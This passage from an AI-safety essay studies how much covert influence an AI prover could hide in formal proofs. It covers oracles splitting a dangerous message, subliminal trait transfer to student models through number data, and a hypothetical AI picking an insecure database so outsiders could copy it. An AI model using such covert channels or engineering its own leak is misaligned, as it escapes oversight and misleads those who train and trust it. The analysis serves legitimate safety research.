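They also explain why splitting an answer can defeat the limit. Suppose a user trusts any message of up to 5 bits but has a question with 1,024 possible answers. Asking two oracles for 5 bits each would produce the answer, but even if each of the 32 possible 5-bit messages is safe alone, some of the 1,024 pairs may not be. If the user can judge the first half only after seeing the second, the oracles could each deliver half of a dangerous message.

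The remedy is to check and reward each part before asking for the next. Formal proofs suit this well because a kernel can check one lemma at a time. But the design also requires an oracle that optimizes only for the reward for its current answer, and no proof checker can confirm that.

### Three sizes of proof

The limit is most informative for short proofs in a standard form. For a ≤ c + 1, standardization left eight versions from the fixed menu of options. If software rejects everything else, the prover has 3 bits of choice, so an effect with p of one in a billion has a chance of at most eight in a billion.

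Without a fixed menu, even short proofs exceed the 30 bits at which that limit stops constraining anything. In CSLib, one of the human-reviewed libraries that Asher and Pellegrino studied, the median proof has 12 tokens. At the 5.15 bits per token that Aryal measured for Mathlib, such a proof takes about 62 bits, so a code-length gate that accepts it guarantees only that the free choice is at most that much. The median proof in CSLib Frontier, an AI-written library on the same subject, has 34 tokens, or about 240 bits at the rate for OpenAI's library. These figures are rough and include text that the theorem forces.

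Benchmark proofs are far beyond the useful range. The AI-written miniF2F proofs averaged 334 tokens before shortening, and a cap at that length leaves at least 106 bits of free choice for unused lines alone. A gate that accepted a proof of that length at OpenAI's rate would have to allow about 2,300 bits, which is about as much choice as a writer has in 1,200 characters of grammatical Russian, by Kolmogorov's estimate.

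For a whole library, the limit is so high that it rules out almost nothing. Tau Ceti, an AI-written library, has 6.5 million lines and 366,101 declarations, 14% of them private. If each private declaration had 16 acceptable names, the names alone would give about 205,000 bits. Software could standardize the names, but one free yes-or-no decision per hundred lines would still leave 65,000 bits.

### Later AI models as readers

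The chance that such choices influence a reader depends on who or what reads the proof. A mathematician will probably not be influenced by which of two equivalent tactics closes a goal. For that reader p may be tiny, and many of the options may have the same effect, in which case the true chance would be far below 2ᵏ × p. But developers may also train later AI models on public proofs, and a model can pick up a pattern that no one has noticed.

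The main evidence for this comes from subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025. They found that one language model could pass a trait to another through data that appeared to have nothing to do with the trait. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the design and repeated it with open models:

1. Instruct a "teacher" model to love a particular animal.
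2. Ask it to continue sequences of three-digit numbers.
3. Discard every reply that contains anything except numbers and separators.
4. Train a "student" model on 10,000 of the remaining replies, without showing it the instruction.
5. Ask the student 50 questions about its preferences, 100 times each.

In one experiment with Qwen2.5-7B, the share of answers that mentioned wolves rose from 8.9% to 50.4%, though the student had seen only numbers. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) adds that a human reader or a language-model judge can find little or no trace of the bias in such data.

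The 50.4% figure depends on the system prompt, a standing instruction at the start of each conversation. The student received the same prompt during training and testing. With an empty prompt during testing, the figure was 12.9%. Nief and colleagues used LoRA, a method that trains a small add-on to the model instead of all its weights. The effect was strongest for add-ons of intermediate size and disappeared when they trained all the weights. They found no transfer for dolphins, and none at all with Llama 3.1.

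Later experiments show that the effect does not require LoRA. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) observed it when they trained all the weights of Pythia-160M, a much smaller model. They also found transfer, though much weaker, between models with different starting weights, training data, sizes and architectures. They counted how often a student's preference for the chosen animal exceeded that of every comparison student trained on numbers from an unbiased model.

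| Teacher and student | Runs above every comparison student | Median gain in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 percentage points |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Pythia and OLMo, two different architectures | 14% | 2.5 |

A proof library written by one model and used to train its successor could therefore influence the successor more than a library written by an unrelated model, especially if the model and its successor share their starting weights.

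Tang and colleagues also replaced the teacher's numbers with independent random ones that matched only how often each number came first in the teacher's replies. The random numbers still produced 40 to 92% of the original effect in the Pythia models and 5 to 36% in OLMo models. If proofs behaved similarly, putting lemmas in a standard order would not be enough, because the frequencies of tactics and cited results would not change.

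None of these experiments used proofs, and the teachers did not choose numbers strategically. The datasets also contained far more free choice than a single proof. If each of the 10,000 replies had three numbers, at about 10 bits each, the total would be about 300,000 bits. That is similar to the estimate for the names in Tau Ceti and about 100,000 times the 3 bits in a short standardized proof. Subliminal learning is therefore a reason for caution about training on whole libraries, but it is only weak evidence about what one proof can do.

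### A limit too loose for long proofs

Real proofs leave hundreds or thousands of bits of free choice, so the limit is uninformative for most of them. Ordinary clean-up does not help much. Bourigault's LeanPolish removed about a fifth of the tokens from the miniF2F proofs. If the code length fell in proportion, it would drop from 2,300 bits to about 1,850, but an effect with p of one in a billion requires fewer than 30.

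A limit above 100% means that the count can't rule out the effect, but it isn't evidence of danger. A prover may not know which proofs would cause the effect, and if it can only generate candidates and test them, it can choose only among those it tests. If it can test a million proofs, its advantage is at most a factor of a million, or about 20 bits, however many valid proofs there are. But a capable prover might construct a harmful proof directly, so the user can't rely on this lower figure.

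The limit still helps in deciding what to let through. The user of a long proof can pass on only the verdict, which carries 1 bit, and keep the proof away from people and training data. If someone needs the proof itself, its safety has to rest on something other than the bit count, such as good reasons to trust the prover.

### Harm without free choice

An answer can also be harmful when the prover has no choice. With k = 0, the limit is 2⁰ × p = p, and p may be large. In *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?*, Christiano imagines asking for a cure for cancer when almost all cures would also wipe out humanity. A cure picked at random would then be just as disastrous as one picked by an AI. Similarly, if someone asks for a program that breaks a widely used code, and exactly one such program fits the length limit, the harm comes from the request.

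Free choice measures how much the prover can add to the risk already in the question. Standard forms and random selection don't change the question's own risk, so the user has to consider what a typical valid answer would do, and sometimes change the specification or not ask the question.

Common flaws are especially hard to limit by counting bits. In the comments on *How to safely use an optimizer*, one reader imagines an AI that plans cancer research and can pick either of two respectable databases, one of which has insecure default settings that would let outsiders copy the AI. The reader argues that one bit of choice would be enough to cause the leak. Another reader replies that one bit in the post's scheme means a choice between two randomly selected plans, not control over whichever detail matters most.

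The reply is right about the count, but the example still shows that an AI needs little choice to deliver a common flaw. If half of all valid plans use the insecure database, a random plan has the flaw with probability 1/2. An AI that can choose between two independent random plans can deliver a flawed one with probability 3/4, so one bit of choice adds 25 percentage points.
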